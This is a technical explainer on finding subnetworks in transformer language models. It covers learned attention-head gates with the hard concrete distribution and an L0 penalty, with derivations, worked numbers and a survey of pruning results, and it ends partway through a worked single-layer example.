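# Finding subnetworks in transformer language models with learned attention-head gates and an L0 penalty

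## Attention heads, the residual stream and pruning

The transformer, introduced in 2017, is the neural network architecture behind most current language models. It contains attention heads, small parallel units that move information from one position in a text to another. A model can have from a few dozen to several thousand of them. To find out which heads matter for a task, researchers can attach a trainable gate to each one, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the head's output. Training leaves the model's own weights unchanged and adjusts the gates to keep performance on the task high, with a fixed penalty for each gate left open. The heads whose gates remain open at the end form a smaller network inside the original one. The method grew out of attempts to make models cheaper to run, and researchers in interpretability, the study of what neural networks compute internally, now use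 it to locate abilities inside a model.

### From text to a prediction

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To generate text, a program picks a token using those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

Each token starts as a vector, a list of $d$ numbers looked up in a table. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with an attention sublayer, which contains the heads, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) sublayer, which processes each token position separately. Each sublayer computes a new vector for every position and adds it to the vector already there. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. At any depth it is the original token vector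 plus the output of every sublayer so far. After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for each vocabulary token. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the results.

Information moves between positions only in the attention sublayers. In the prompt "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model predicts the next word from the vector at the final "to", which contains no information about Mary until some attention head moves it there.

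### What one head computes

Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$ as it enters a layer. Head $h$ has three matrices of its own, which produce a query, a key and a value at each position:

$$q_i = x_i W_Q^h, \qquad k_j = x_j W_K^h, \qquad v_j = x_j W_V^h .$$

These vectors are short, often 64 or 128 numbers; call that length $d_h$. The query works like a search term and the keys like labels on the positions up to and including $i$. The better a key matches the query, the more weight the head puts on that position:

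$$a_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_{j \le i}\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right), \qquad z_i^h = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j .$$

The result $z_i^h$ is a weighted average of the values. It has only $d_h$ entries, so an output projection maps it back to the width of the residual stream.

Descriptions of the transformer usually present that last step for all $H$ heads of a layer at once: lay the vectors $z_i^1, \dots, z_i^H$ end to end and multiply by one large matrix $W_O$. But a matrix product of this kind splits into blocks. Cut $W_O$ into $H$ horizontal strips, one for each head, and

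$$\left[z_i^1, \dots, z_i^H\right] W_O \;=\; \sum_{h=1}^{H} z_i^h\, W_O^h .$$

Nothing here is approximate. As Elhage and colleagues explain, the version with one large matrix is popular because it runs efficiently, while the sum makes it plain that the heads of a layer operate independently and each add their own vector to the residual stream. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, use the same split to write a whole layer as two additions:

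$$x_i^{\text{mid}} = x_i + \sum_{h=1}^{H} z_i^h W_O^h, \qquad x_i^{\text{next}} = x_i^{\text{mid}} + \operatorname{MLP}(x_i^{\text{mid}}) .$$

(Both formulas leave out bias terms and the normalisation step that rescales the stream before each sublayer.)

Once the output is a sum with one term per head, a gate for each head is easy to add:

$$x_i^{\text{mid}} = x_i + \sum_{h=1}^{H} g_h\, z_i^h W_O^h .$$

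When $g_h = 1$ for every head, this is the original model. Setting one gate to 0 deletes only that head's term. Because $g_h$ is a single number, multiplying the head's result by it before or after the output projection has the same effect. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, so 144 gates cover all of its attention heads.

In many newer models, several query heads share one set of keys and values. To make the model smaller, *Prune, Update and Trim* (2026) therefore removes a shared key-value head together with all the query heads that depend on it. Query heads can still be gated separately, because each has its own attention weights and its own strip of $W_O$.

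The heads are independent only within a layer. Later heads and MLP sublayers take their input from the summed residual stream, so deleting one head's output changes their inputs and therefore their outputs.

### Pruning, ablation and masks

Ablating a component means replacing its output with something uninformative and measuring how the model's behaviour changes. Zero ablation replaces the output with a vector of zeros, as a closed gate does. Mean ablation replaces it with the component's average output over some dataset. Pruning, unlike ablation, is meant to be permanent, and it can remove single weights or whole units such as heads. A mask is the full list of gate values for a model, normally all 0 or 1 by the end, and the subnetwork is the part of the model that the mask leaves active.

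People prune for two reasons, and the older one is to make models faster and smaller. Deleting whole heads leaves smaller dense matrices that run faster on any machine, whereas deleting scattered individual weights leaves zeros that ordinary hardware cannot exploit. *Differentiable Subset Pruning of Transformer Heads* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2021) reports removing more than 90% of the 144 heads in BERT, a text-processing model. This made inference about 33% faster and the model about 24% smaller, with accuracy still near 80% on a standard test of whether one sentence follows from another. These savings require deleting the heads, because a mask that multiplies a head's output by zero is applied after the computer has calculated that output.

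The other reason to prune is to find which parts of a model perform a given task. *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (Cao, Sanh and Rush, 2021) tests whether language models encode particular linguistic properties. The usual test trains a small extra network on the model's internal vectors, but that network may learn the task itself. The paper instead searches within the model for a subnetwork that already performs the task. This method scored higher than the usual test on trained models and lower on random ones, as a good test should.

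Someone who wants a model that takes less compute to run can retrain the weights that remain after pruning, but someone who wants to explain an existing model can retrain them only a little, if at all. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) notes that if the remaining heads change too much during retraining, they no longer correspond one to one with the original model's heads.

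### Most heads can go, one at a time

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) made attention heads an obvious target for pruning with *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*. They took a trained English-to-French translation model with 16 heads in each attention sublayer, zeroed one head at a time and re-scored the translations with BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. The full model scored 36.05. Of the 96 heads in the encoder, the half of the model that processes the source sentence, only 8 made a statistically significant difference when removed, and 4 of those 8 removals improved the score. Most attention sublayers could be reduced to a single head with little loss, but reducing the last sublayer that links the decoder to the encoder to its best head lowered the score by at least 13.5 points.

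They then removed heads cumulatively from across the whole model, in order of how sensitive the model's error was to each head's mask value. They could remove about 20% of the translation model's heads and about 40% of BERT's before quality fell noticeably.

Larger and more recent models also seem to have many heads that a given task doesn't need. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) trained gates on frozen Llama 3 models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They counted a head as irrelevant if its gate opened or closed according to which way a weak penalty pushed it. By that criterion, 63.0% of heads were irrelevant to a set of syntax tasks and 64.6% to commonsense questions, but only 39.0% to mathematics.

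Michel and colleagues concluded that most heads are "redundant given the rest of the model". The condition matters because the effects of removing single heads can't be added together to predict the effect of removing many. The 96 single-head differences they report for the encoder sum to a gain of more than two BLEU points, which would mean that removing every encoder head improves translation. But when they pruned 80% of the encoder's heads together, the score dropped to around 30.

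### Why single removals mislead

If heads A and B supply the same information and one copy is enough, removing either one alone does not hurt performance. A ranking based on single removals therefore puts both at the bottom. Pruning from the bottom up then removes both heads while keeping a head C that contributes a little on its own.

For heads in the same sublayer, the algebra is short. Xu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlation-Aware Structured Pruning for Large Language Models*, measure the damage from removing a set $S$ of units as the expected squared change in the sublayer's output. Writing $c^h = z^h W_O^h$ for a head's contribution, that is

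$$\mathbb{E}\Big\|\sum_{h \in S} c^h\Big\|^2 = \sum_{h \in S} \mathbb{E}\|c^h\|^2 \;+\; \sum_{\substack{h,h' \in S \\ h \neq h'}} \mathbb{E}\,\langle c^h, c^{h'}\rangle .$$

Scoring heads separately captures the first sum and drops the second. The dropped terms are positive when two heads add similar vectors, so removing both does more damage than the sum of their separate scores. They are negative when the vectors oppose each other, because the effects of removing the two heads partly cancel.

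Interactions between layers are harder to write down and can be larger. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that when one layer of attention heads is ablated, a later layer appears to take over its function, which is now called self-repair. The best-studied case is the sentence about Mary and John. In GPT-2 small, three heads account for much of the gap between the score of "Mary" and the lower score of "John". *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ablating all three changes this gap by only 0.28, out of 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. Ablating all eleven heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

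Gong and colleagues also construct a case in which a fully dormant backup and a useless head have the same activations, gradients and single-ablation effect in the intact model. No score computed from those quantities can tell the two apart, even with exact measurements. This proves only that such cases can exist, and real backups may not be fully dormant. Still, when they ranked GPT-2 small's heads by single ablation, the ranking separated the eight known backups from the other heads with a score of 0.603, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ranking heads by how much their effect grew once the three main heads were removed scored 0.941, but this requires knowing the main heads beforehand.

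Researchers still disagree about what happens inside the model during self-repair. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating components were already pushing against the main signal in the intact model, in proportion to its strength, so removing the signal removes that push rather than switching anything on. Most of their evidence concerns individual directions in the weights on a true-or-false task, though seven of the ten heads they could test on the Mary-and-John task fit the same pattern. For pruning, both accounts imply that the effect of removing a single head understates what that head was doing.

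How badly it does so varies by model. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) examined answers in vision-language models that flipped when a whole group of heads was ablated. In Qwen-VL 7B, where the group had 21 heads, 85.5% of those answers could not be flipped by ablating any single head. In PaliGemma 3B the figure was 35.3%, and one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect.

To compare the alternatives, Li and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on the sentence-pair test, froze it, and then either learned scores for all heads together by gradient descent or removed heads by the sensitivity ranking of Michel and colleagues. The ranking was not a naive one, since they recomputed the scores as heads were removed. With 24 of 144 heads left, the learned selection kept accuracy above 70% and the ranking fell below 50%, on a test with three possible answers. The two methods differ in other ways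 too, so joint selection may not account for all of this gap of more than 20 points.

### The number of possible subsets

Trying every subset of heads to find the best small one would take too long. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, used trained gates to prune an encoder with 48 heads, which have $2^{48}$ subsets, or about $2.8 \times 10^{14}$. Testing them all at a thousand evaluations per second would take almost 9,000 years. Considering only subsets of exactly 10 heads reduces the number to about 6.5 billion, which would take 76 days at the same speed. But GPT-2 small has $2^{144}$ subsets, roughly $2 \times 10^{43}$, and a model with 70 billion parameters has thousands of heads, as Singh (2026) points out in *Not All Attention Is Equal*. An efficient exact method is also unlikely to exist. Even the simplified problem that Xu and colleagues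 pose, which stays inside one sublayer and considers only pairs, is NP-hard, and no known algorithm solves such problems in polynomial time.

Greedy removal takes less computation. It removes the head whose removal does the least harm, re-scores the rest, and repeats, which takes at most 1,176 evaluations for 48 heads. It handles the duplicate pair A and B correctly, because removing B does measurable harm once A is gone. It can fail on a pair whose contributions cancel. Removing either head alone does harm, so it keeps both, even though removing them together would do almost none.

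Training the gates avoids having to choose heads one at a time. If each gate $g_h$ can take any value between 0 and 1, one backward pass through the model gives the gradient of the error with respect to every gate, with the others held at their current values. All the gates can then be adjusted together over many steps, though this isn't guaranteed to find the best subset. The number of open gates has no useful gradient, because it changes in whole-number jumps. Voita and colleagues dealt with this by drawing each gate at random from a hard concrete distribution, which can produce exactly 0 or exactly 1 and still lets gradients through.

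## How a gate and a penalty on open gates are made trainable

Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization*, introduced the hard concrete distribution to switch off parts of a neural network during training. They worked on image classifiers, put gates on neurons and feature maps, and trained the gates and weights together. Voita and colleagues later applied the gates to attention heads. The mathematics is the same for all of these gates, whether or not the weights are also trained. The derivation below therefore holds the weights fixed and writes the loss as a function of the gates alone.

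### The objective, and why it counts gates

Let $g = (g_1, \dots, g_n)$ be the gates of all $n$ heads in the model and $L(g)$ the average loss on the training data. The aim is to minimise

$$L(g) + \lambda \sum_{h=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[g_h \neq 0] .$$

The second term is the L0 penalty, $\lambda$ times the number of nonzero gates. Gradient descent can't use this count directly, because its slope is zero everywhere except at the jump where a gate reaches exactly 0.

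An L1 penalty, $\lambda \sum_h |g_h|$, avoids the problem by adding up the gate values instead of counting the open gates. Its slope is $\lambda$ at every positive gate value, which makes it easy to train, but it also shrinks the gates that stay open. Suppose one gate contributes $\tfrac{c}{2}(1-g)^2$ to the loss, so the model does best with that head at full strength. Adding $\lambda g$ moves the minimum to $g = 1 - \lambda/c$, which is 0.8 when $c = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.02$. Under the L0 penalty, the minimum can only be at $g = 1$, where the loss plus penalty is 0.02, or at $g = 0$, where it is 0.05, so the gate stays at exactly 1.

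In their tutorial on the method, *Sparsifying Parametric Models with L0 Regularization*, Botteghi and Fasel (2024) give this shrinkage as the reason to avoid L1. Shrinkage matters more for interpretability than for compression, because a head running at 0.8 of its strength is not quite the head that the model learned to use. L1 has another weakness if the weights are trainable, because dividing a gate by ten and multiplying the head's output matrix by ten cuts that gate's penalty by a factor of ten without changing the model's behaviour. Some later work on attention heads nevertheless uses soft gates with an L1-style term.

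### Replacing each gate by a coin flip

The first step towards a usable gradient is to make the gates random. Let head $h$ be open with probability $\pi_h$ and closed otherwise, independently of the others. A variable of this kind, which is 1 with some probability and 0 otherwise, has a Bernoulli distribution. Write $b$ for the resulting mask and minimise the average:

$$\mathbb{E}[L(b)] + \lambda \sum_{h} \pi_h .$$

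The penalty now has slope $\lambda$ in every $\pi_h$. The expected loss is smooth as well, and its slope has a simple meaning:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \pi_h}\, \mathbb{E}[L(b)] = \mathbb{E}[L \mid b_h = 1] - \mathbb{E}[L \mid b_h = 0] .$$

This is the average effect of opening head $h$ while the other heads flip at random. Single removals measure the same effect with all the others open, so they miss duplicates such as heads A and B in the previous section. Suppose that the loss rises by $d$ only if both are closed. If B is open 80% of the time, opening A lowers the expected loss by $0.2d$. The part of the objective that involves the pair is

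$$d\,(1-\pi_A)(1-\pi_B) + \lambda(\pi_A + \pi_B),$$

and for $\lambda < d$ its minimum has one head open and the other closed, which is the right answer. The formula doesn't favour either head, so whichever gate happens to get ahead early in training tends to win.

The objective is linear in each $\pi_h$ when the others are fixed, so it has a minimum at $\pi_h = 0$ or $\pi_h = 1$. The coin-flip problem therefore always has a solution in which every probability is 0 or 1, which is a definite mask.

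The slope is hard to estimate. Computing the difference above directly takes two runs of the model per head, or 288 for GPT-2 small, for each random setting of the other heads. REINFORCE, a general-purpose estimator, needs only the losses of sampled masks, but its estimates vary so much from sample to sample that it is impractical without extra methods to reduce the variance. Straight-through gates, which are hard in the forward pass and smooth in the backward pass, take little computation but give biased gradients. Louizos and colleagues instead changed the distribution of the gates.

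### The hard concrete distribution

Each head's gate can be opened or closed by a weighted coin flip, with the weighting set by a number $\log\alpha$. A computer draws $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1, computes the noise $\epsilon = \log u - \log(1-u)$, and opens the gate when $\epsilon + \log\alpha > 0$. The noise has a logistic distribution, because $\epsilon \le x$ exactly when $u \le \operatorname{sigmoid}(x)$, which happens with probability $\operatorname{sigmoid}(x)$. The gate is therefore open with probability $1 - \operatorname{sigmoid}(-\log\alpha) = \operatorname{sigmoid}(\log\alpha)$. A large positive $\log\alpha$ keeps it open nearly always, and a large negative one keeps it closed nearly always.

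The hard threshold at zero is what blocks the gradient, because a small change in $\log\alpha$ almost never changes which side of the threshold a given draw falls on. The next move is to replace it with a steep but smooth curve:

$$s = \operatorname{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{\log u - \log(1-u) + \log\alpha}{\beta}\right).$$

This $s$ has the binary concrete distribution, which two groups proposed independently in 2016. "Concrete" is a contraction of "continuous relaxation of discrete". The constant $\beta$ is a temperature. As it approaches 0, the curve approaches the threshold and $s$ approaches a coin flip between 0 and 1. Values of $\beta$ between 0 and 1 keep the curve smooth but make draws of $s$ cluster near 0 and 1.

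A sigmoid never reaches 0 or 1, however, so a head gated by $s$ would never quite close. Louizos and colleagues therefore stretch $s$ to an interval $(\gamma, \zeta)$ slightly wider than $(0,1)$ and clip whatever sticks out:

$$\bar{s} = s(\zeta - \gamma) + \gamma, \qquad g = \min(1, \max(0, \bar{s})) .$$

Draws below 0 become exactly 0 and draws above 1 become exactly 1, which gives the hard concrete distribution. The original experiments used $\beta = 2/3$, $\gamma = -0.1$ and $\zeta = 1.1$, and most later papers copy them. Only $\log\alpha$ is learned, with one value per head.

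For the draw $u = 0.3$ and $\log\alpha = 0$, the sigmoid gives $s = 0.219$ and stretching gives $\bar{s} = 0.163$, which is also the gate's value. With $\log\alpha = 1$, the same draw gives a gate of 0.57. With $\log\alpha = -1$, $\bar{s}$ is about $-0.03$, so the gate is clipped to exactly 0.

The example also shows how the gradient gets through. All the randomness sits in $u$, whose distribution contains nothing to learn. Once $u$ is drawn, the gate is an ordinary function of $\log\alpha$, and for any draw that the clipping leaves alone

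$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial \log\alpha} = \frac{(\zeta-\gamma)\, s(1-s)}{\beta} .$$

At $u = 0.3$ and $\log\alpha = 0$, this is 0.31. Rewriting a random quantity as a fixed function of a parameter and outside noise is called the reparameterisation trick. The backward pass gives the other factor, the slope of the loss with respect to the gate. In the previous section's notation, this slope is the dot product between the loss gradient in the residual stream and the vector that the head adds there, summed over token positions. One forward and one backward pass therefore give a gradient estimate for every head. Voita and colleagues sample new gate values for each batch of text.

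When clipping applies, the derivative is zero, so that draw contributes nothing to the gradient of the loss with respect to $\log\alpha$. Louizos and colleagues acknowledge this drawback but don't expect it to be a problem, because rectified linear units, which are common in neural networks, block gradients in a similar way. Averaged over the noise, the gate is a smooth function of $\log\alpha$ even where the noise-free gate would be stuck at 0 or 1.

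Anyone implementing the method should take the sampling formula from the original paper. *The Heuristic Core* (Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen, 2024) uses these gates to find subnetworks in BERT, but the formula in its appendix has $u/(1-u)$ instead of $\log(u/(1-u))$ and puts $\log\alpha$ outside the division by $\beta$. Since $u/(1-u)$ is never negative, that formula cannot give a gate below 0.5 at $\log\alpha = 0$. This may just be a typesetting slip. The tutorial by Botteghi and Fasel also misprints the penalty, omitting a minus sign and so taking the logarithm of a negative number.

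### The expected penalty

The number of open gates is now random, and its expected value is the sum of the probabilities that each gate is not zero. Those probabilities have an exact formula, so the penalty needs no sampling. A gate is non-zero when $\bar{s} > 0$, which means

$$s > \frac{-\gamma}{\zeta-\gamma} .$$

Apply the inverse of the sigmoid, $\log\frac{s}{1-s}$, to both sides. The left side becomes $(\epsilon + \log\alpha)/\beta$ and the right side simplifies to $\log\frac{-\gamma}{\zeta}$. So the gate is open when

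$$\epsilon > \beta\log\frac{-\gamma}{\zeta} - \log\alpha .$$

Because $\epsilon$ is logistic, the probability that it exceeds $x$ is $\operatorname{sigmoid}(-x)$. Hence

$$P(g_h \neq 0) = \operatorname{sigmoid}\!\left(\log\alpha_h - \beta\log\frac{-\gamma}{\zeta}\right),$$

and the full training objective is

$$\mathbb{E}[L(g)] + \lambda \sum_h \operatorname{sigmoid}\!\left(\log\alpha_h - \beta\log\frac{-\gamma}{\zeta}\right).$$

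With the usual constants, $-\beta\log\frac{-\gamma}{\zeta} = \tfrac{2}{3}\log 11 \approx 1.60$. A gate is then exactly 0 with probability $\operatorname{sigmoid}(-1.60 - \log\alpha)$ and, by symmetry, exactly 1 with probability $\operatorname{sigmoid}(\log\alpha - 1.60)$. If $p$ is the probability that the gate is open, the slope of the penalty with respect to $\log\alpha$ is $\lambda p(1-p)$.

| $\log\alpha$ | exactly 0 | in between | exactly 1 | slope of penalty |
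|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.159 λ |
| −1 | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.229 λ |
| 0 | 0.17 | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.140 λ |
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.064 λ |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.80 | 0.010 λ |

The penalty's slope is greatest at $\log\alpha \approx -1.6$, where the gate is as likely to be open as closed, and shrinks on both sides. At $\log\alpha = 3$ it is a fourteenth of its value at 0, and at $\log\alpha = 5$ about a hundredth, so the penalty has almost no effect on a gate that has settled wide open. On the closed side the slope starts to shrink farther from 0, and by $\log\alpha = -6$ it is down to $0.012\lambda$. The gradient from the loss shrinks too, since at $\log\alpha = -6$ nearly 99% of draws are exactly 0 and carry no gradient. A head that is this far closed will rarely reopen, even if the heads that made it redundant close later.

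*L0onie* (2022), which uses hard concrete gates to compress images stored as small neural networks, explains why fixing each gate at a typical value, such as its median, and penalising that value fails. Once the median reaches 0, its gradient with respect to $\log\alpha$ is exactly zero and the gate can never move again. The gradient of the open probability gets small but doesn't vanish, so penalising that probability avoids the problem.

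### What λ costs

The penalty is added to the loss, so $\lambda$ is the amount each kept head adds, in the units of the loss. If the loss is cross-entropy in nats per token (a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms), then $\lambda = 0.01$ means that a head must lower the cross-entropy by at least 0.01 nats per token to be worth keeping. Keeping all 144 heads of GPT-2 small would add 1.44 nats per token to the loss.

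Values of $\lambda$ can be compared only between experiments that normalise the loss and the count in the same way. Louizos and colleagues give values such as $0.1/N$, where $N$ is the number of training examples and the loss is an average over them. Multiplying through by $N$ shows that each retained parameter has to reduce the loss summed over the training set by 0.1 nats. They also interpret $\lambda$ in Bayesian terms as the amount of information about the data, in nats, that one retained parameter can encode. Two older rules for choosing between statistical models also penalise each parameter. The Akaike criterion adds one nat per parameter to the summed loss, and the Bayesian information criterion adds half the logarithm of $N$. In the networks of Louizos and colleagues, a gate shared by many weights is penalised by $\lambda$ for each of those weights, so gates on larger groups have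 larger penalties. Heads within one model are normally the same size, so every head's gate can have the same penalty.

For coin-flip gates, the slope of the objective in $\pi_h$ is $\lambda$ minus the head's average benefit, so a head breaks even when that benefit is exactly $\lambda$, whatever the current value of $\pi_h$. Hard concrete gates do not have this property. *The Flip Side of the Reweighted Coin* (2021), a theoretical paper on random gating, points out that the method substitutes a distribution that can be differentiated rather than solving the coin-flip problem. Louizos and colleagues call their own objective a close surrogate.

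The swap can change which heads are kept. Suppose a head lowers the loss by $\Delta$ when fully open and by a proportional amount when partly open. Fully opening the gate is better than closing it only if $\Delta > \lambda$. But gradient descent follows the slopes of the loss and the penalty at the gate's current position, so the break-even $\Delta$ depends on $\log\alpha$. With the usual constants, it is $2.9\lambda$ at $\log\alpha = -3$, $0.64\lambda$ at $0$, and $0.18\lambda$ at $3$. A head with $\Delta = 0.5\lambda$ should therefore be removed, but if its gate starts at $\log\alpha = 3$, training opens it further. Once a gate has reached $\log\alpha = -3$, training reopens it only if $\Delta$ is nearly three times $\lambda$ or more. Real losses are not linear in the gate, so these figures are only a guide, but they imply that the final mask depends on the gates' starting values as well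 as on $\lambda$. Most experiments start with the gates mostly open, which favours keeping heads.

$\lambda$ is also awkward to tune. Gallego-Posada, Ramirez and colleagues (2022), in *Controlled Sparsity via Constrained Optimization*, trained an 18-layer image classifier with a wide range of values. More than 80% of the gates stayed open over several orders of magnitude of $\lambda$, and then the share dropped suddenly to below 40%. On a much smaller network, finding a $\lambda$ that left half of the gates open, to within one percentage point, took at least six complete training runs. Because the loss is not convex, some levels of sparsity may be unreachable with any value of $\lambda$. They propose setting the target sparsity directly as a constraint instead.

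Voita and colleagues trained models with a series of $\lambda$ values, each leaving fewer heads than the one before, to see which kinds of head were removed last.

### Turning the trained gates into a mask

Training ends with a value of $\log\alpha$ for each head, and someone who wants to use or study the subnetwork needs a single number for each gate. Louizos and colleagues drop the noise and the temperature and clip what remains:

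$$\hat{g} = \min\!\big(1, \max(0,\ \operatorname{sigmoid}(\log\alpha)(\zeta-\gamma)+\gamma)\big).$$

They don't give a reason for this choice. Gallego-Posada and colleagues note that it is neither the mean of the gate, as later descriptions sometimes say, nor the median. They use the median instead, which requires dividing $\log\alpha$ by $\beta$ inside the sigmoid. Voita and colleagues set each gate to 0 or 1, whichever has the higher probability. With the usual constants, that means 0 for a negative $\log\alpha$ and 1 for a positive one.

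| $\log\alpha$ | Louizos and colleagues | median | Voita and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 1 | 1 |

The true mean at $\log\alpha = -1$ is 0.29. All three rules agree when $\log\alpha$ is above about 2.4 or below about $-2.4$, so the choice of rule hardly matters if the gates have settled outside that range, but it can decide the result if many have stopped inside it.

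Fractional gates do no harm in compression, since the programmer can multiply the weights behind each gate by its value and delete the gate. They are a problem when the goal is to explain what the original model does. A head with a gate value of 0.22 is only partly present, so counting it as "open" overstates its part. Voita's rule gives a clean list of heads, but it makes the tested network abruptly different from the trained one. Bhaskar and colleagues instead searched for the cut-off that brought the share of removed components closest to their target. The cut-off was 0.5 when they aimed to remove half of the components and 0.35 when they aimed to remove 70%.

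The fractional rule can also leave the final network less sparse than it was during training. Under the formula of Louizos and colleagues, a gate is exactly 0 only if $\log\alpha$ is below about −2.4, and at that threshold 69% of its training draws are already 0. The final network can therefore contain nonzero gates that were shut in two thirds of the training batches. Gale, Elsen and Hooker (2019) report an extreme case in *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks*, where an image classifier had many zeros during training but none in its final parameters.

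### Why gates settle near 0 or 1

Voita and colleagues observed that their gates ended up almost completely closed or almost completely open. The penalty is meant to close gates, but nothing in the objective rewards a gate for being exactly 1 rather than, say, 0.7, since the penalty is the same for both. They describe the move to fully open as "not being explicitly encouraged" and attribute it to the noise.

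At $\log\alpha = 0$ the gate's standard deviation is 0.38, so from batch to batch the head's output might be missing, halved or at full strength. At $\log\alpha = 3$ the standard deviation is 0.18, and it keeps falling as $\log\alpha$ grows. If the loss curves upwards as a function of the gate, random variation around any value raises the average loss by roughly half the curvature times the variance. With $\beta$ fixed, the only way to reduce the variance is to move $\log\alpha$ away from zero. When later layers rely on a head, the average loss is therefore lower if its gate is open and steady, and an open gate varies least when it is always 1.

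Gates are not guaranteed to settle at fully open or fully closed, though. Suppose the loss is $\tfrac{c}{2}(g - 0.5)^2$, which is lowest with the head at half strength. A gate fixed at either end gives a loss of $0.125c$. A noisy gate at $\log\alpha = 0$ gives an average loss of only $0.074c$, because many of its draws fall near one half. If $\lambda$ is less than about $0.06c$, the middle position has a lower total loss than either end, even including the penalty. A coin-flip gate would not have this advantage, since it never takes the value one half.

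*REBAR* (2017), a paper on estimating gradients for yes-or-no variables, showed the same failure for the plain concrete distribution in a toy problem with one random bit. The best solution sets the bit to a definite value, but training with the concrete distribution left it random. Lowering the temperature fixed this. Trained language models may be less prone to this failure than the toy problem because their weights were learned with every head at strength 1, but a head's best strength can change as the gates on other heads close.

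Some recent work uses settings that make gate values strictly between 0 and 1 rarer. *BFHD* (2026), which puts hard concrete gates on the outputs of a model that translates between clinical assessments, sets the temperature to 1/8 and stretches the interval to $[-1, 2]$. At $\log\alpha = 0$, about 96% of draws are then exactly 0 or 1, compared with 34% under the original settings. Only the remaining 4% or so carry any gradient from the loss, and those gradients are larger, which makes training noisier.

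Whether the gates settle at 0 or 1 also depends on their learning rate. Gallego-Posada and colleagues tracked the medians of the gates in small digit classifiers. The medians clustered around 0.8 after the first epochs, and most were at 0 or 1 by the 50th. In a much larger image network, with a gate learning rate of 0.1, the medians barely separated and stayed fractional through the end of training. At learning rates of 1 and 6, they spread out and gathered at 0 and 1, faster at 6.

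### Reliability on large networks

The original experiments were small by today's standards. On standard sets of small images, Louizos and colleagues matched or slightly improved on the accuracy of networks trained with dropout, a common technique that switches off random units during training. On CIFAR-10, the error was 3.83%, compared with 3.89% for dropout.

Gale and colleagues tested the method at a larger scale in 2019, in a comparison that took more than 4,000 training runs. They gated individual weights and trained two models from scratch: a translation transformer and ResNet-50, an image classifier with 25.5 million parameters. On the transformer, the method was among the best at low and medium sparsity, but at high sparsity it did worse than magnitude pruning, which deletes the weights with the smallest absolute values. Magnitude pruning also trained 1.24 times as fast. In hundreds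 of runs on ResNet-50, the model either kept all its weights and its full accuracy, or lost weights and did no better than random guessing. Changing the starting values, the temperature and the rule for fixing gates did not help.

Three years later, Gallego-Posada and colleagues traced the failure to the gates' learning rate and to weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. At the original learning rate of 0.1, the gates hardly moved. Raising it to 6 on one family of networks and to 1 on ResNet-50 separated them. In the original formulation, closing a gate also removes the decay penalty on its weights, which pushes training to close more gates. In one test, about 60% of the gates closed when the target was 30%. They fixed this by stopping the gradient of the decay term from reaching the gates.

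With both changes, ResNet-50 became trainable. Its validation error rose from 23.9% unpruned to 25.5% with about 70% of the gates open, 27.5% with half open, and 29.7% with 30% open. When both methods had to keep half of the units in every layer, the error was 27.9% for learned gates without further training and 29.2% for magnitude pruning after 20 epochs of fine-tuning. These runs differ from the failed experiment because they gate whole feature maps instead of single weights and, on ResNet-50, use a sparsity constraint instead of a fixed $\lambda$. But feature maps are closer to attention heads than single weights are, and the learning-rate diagnosis also held for fixed penalties.

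Training remained sensitive to the learning rate in later work. Bhaskar and colleagues report that changing it by a factor of three made training unstable, and *BFHD* found that using one learning rate for both gates and weights either made the gates unstable or damaged the rest of the model. Freezing the weights removes the loophole, because there is no weight decay to interfere, but the gates' learning rate still has to be chosen carefully.

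The gates' starting point also matters. Gallego-Posada and colleagues compared two ResNet-50 runs that aimed for the same sparsity. The run that began with 99% of its gates open in expectation had lower error throughout training than the one that began with 92%. Even starting with most gates open disturbs a trained language model. Gale and colleagues started their transformer's gates at $\log\alpha = 2.197$, which they describe as a dropout rate of 10%. A gate at that value is exactly 0 in 2% of draws, but it is below 1 in 35% of them. The same start in GPT-2 small would leave about 51 of the 144 heads at less than full strength in the first batch.

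## What happens when a gate, or every gate in a layer, is closed

The effect of closing a gate depends on what the rest of the model does with the altered residual stream.

### One layer, worked through

Most current language models are pre-norm, meaning that each sublayer takes a normalised copy of the stream as input and adds its result to the unnormalised stream. With $c^h$ again standing for head $h$'s contribution at one token position, a gated layer computes

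$$x' = x + \sum_h g_h\, c^h, \qquad x'' = x' + \operatorname{MLP}(\operatorname{norm}(x')) .$$

In a small example, the stream has two entries, $x = (7, 1)$, and two heads contribute $c^1 = (-6, 0)$ and $c^2 = (0, 6)$. The norm divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries. The MLP multiplies the first normalised entry by 5 and adds the result to the second entry of the stream.

| Gates | $x'$ | $\operatorname{norm}(x')$ | MLP adds | $x''$ |
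|---|---|---|---|---|
| both open | (1, 7) | (0.2, 1.4) | (0, 1) | (1, 8) |
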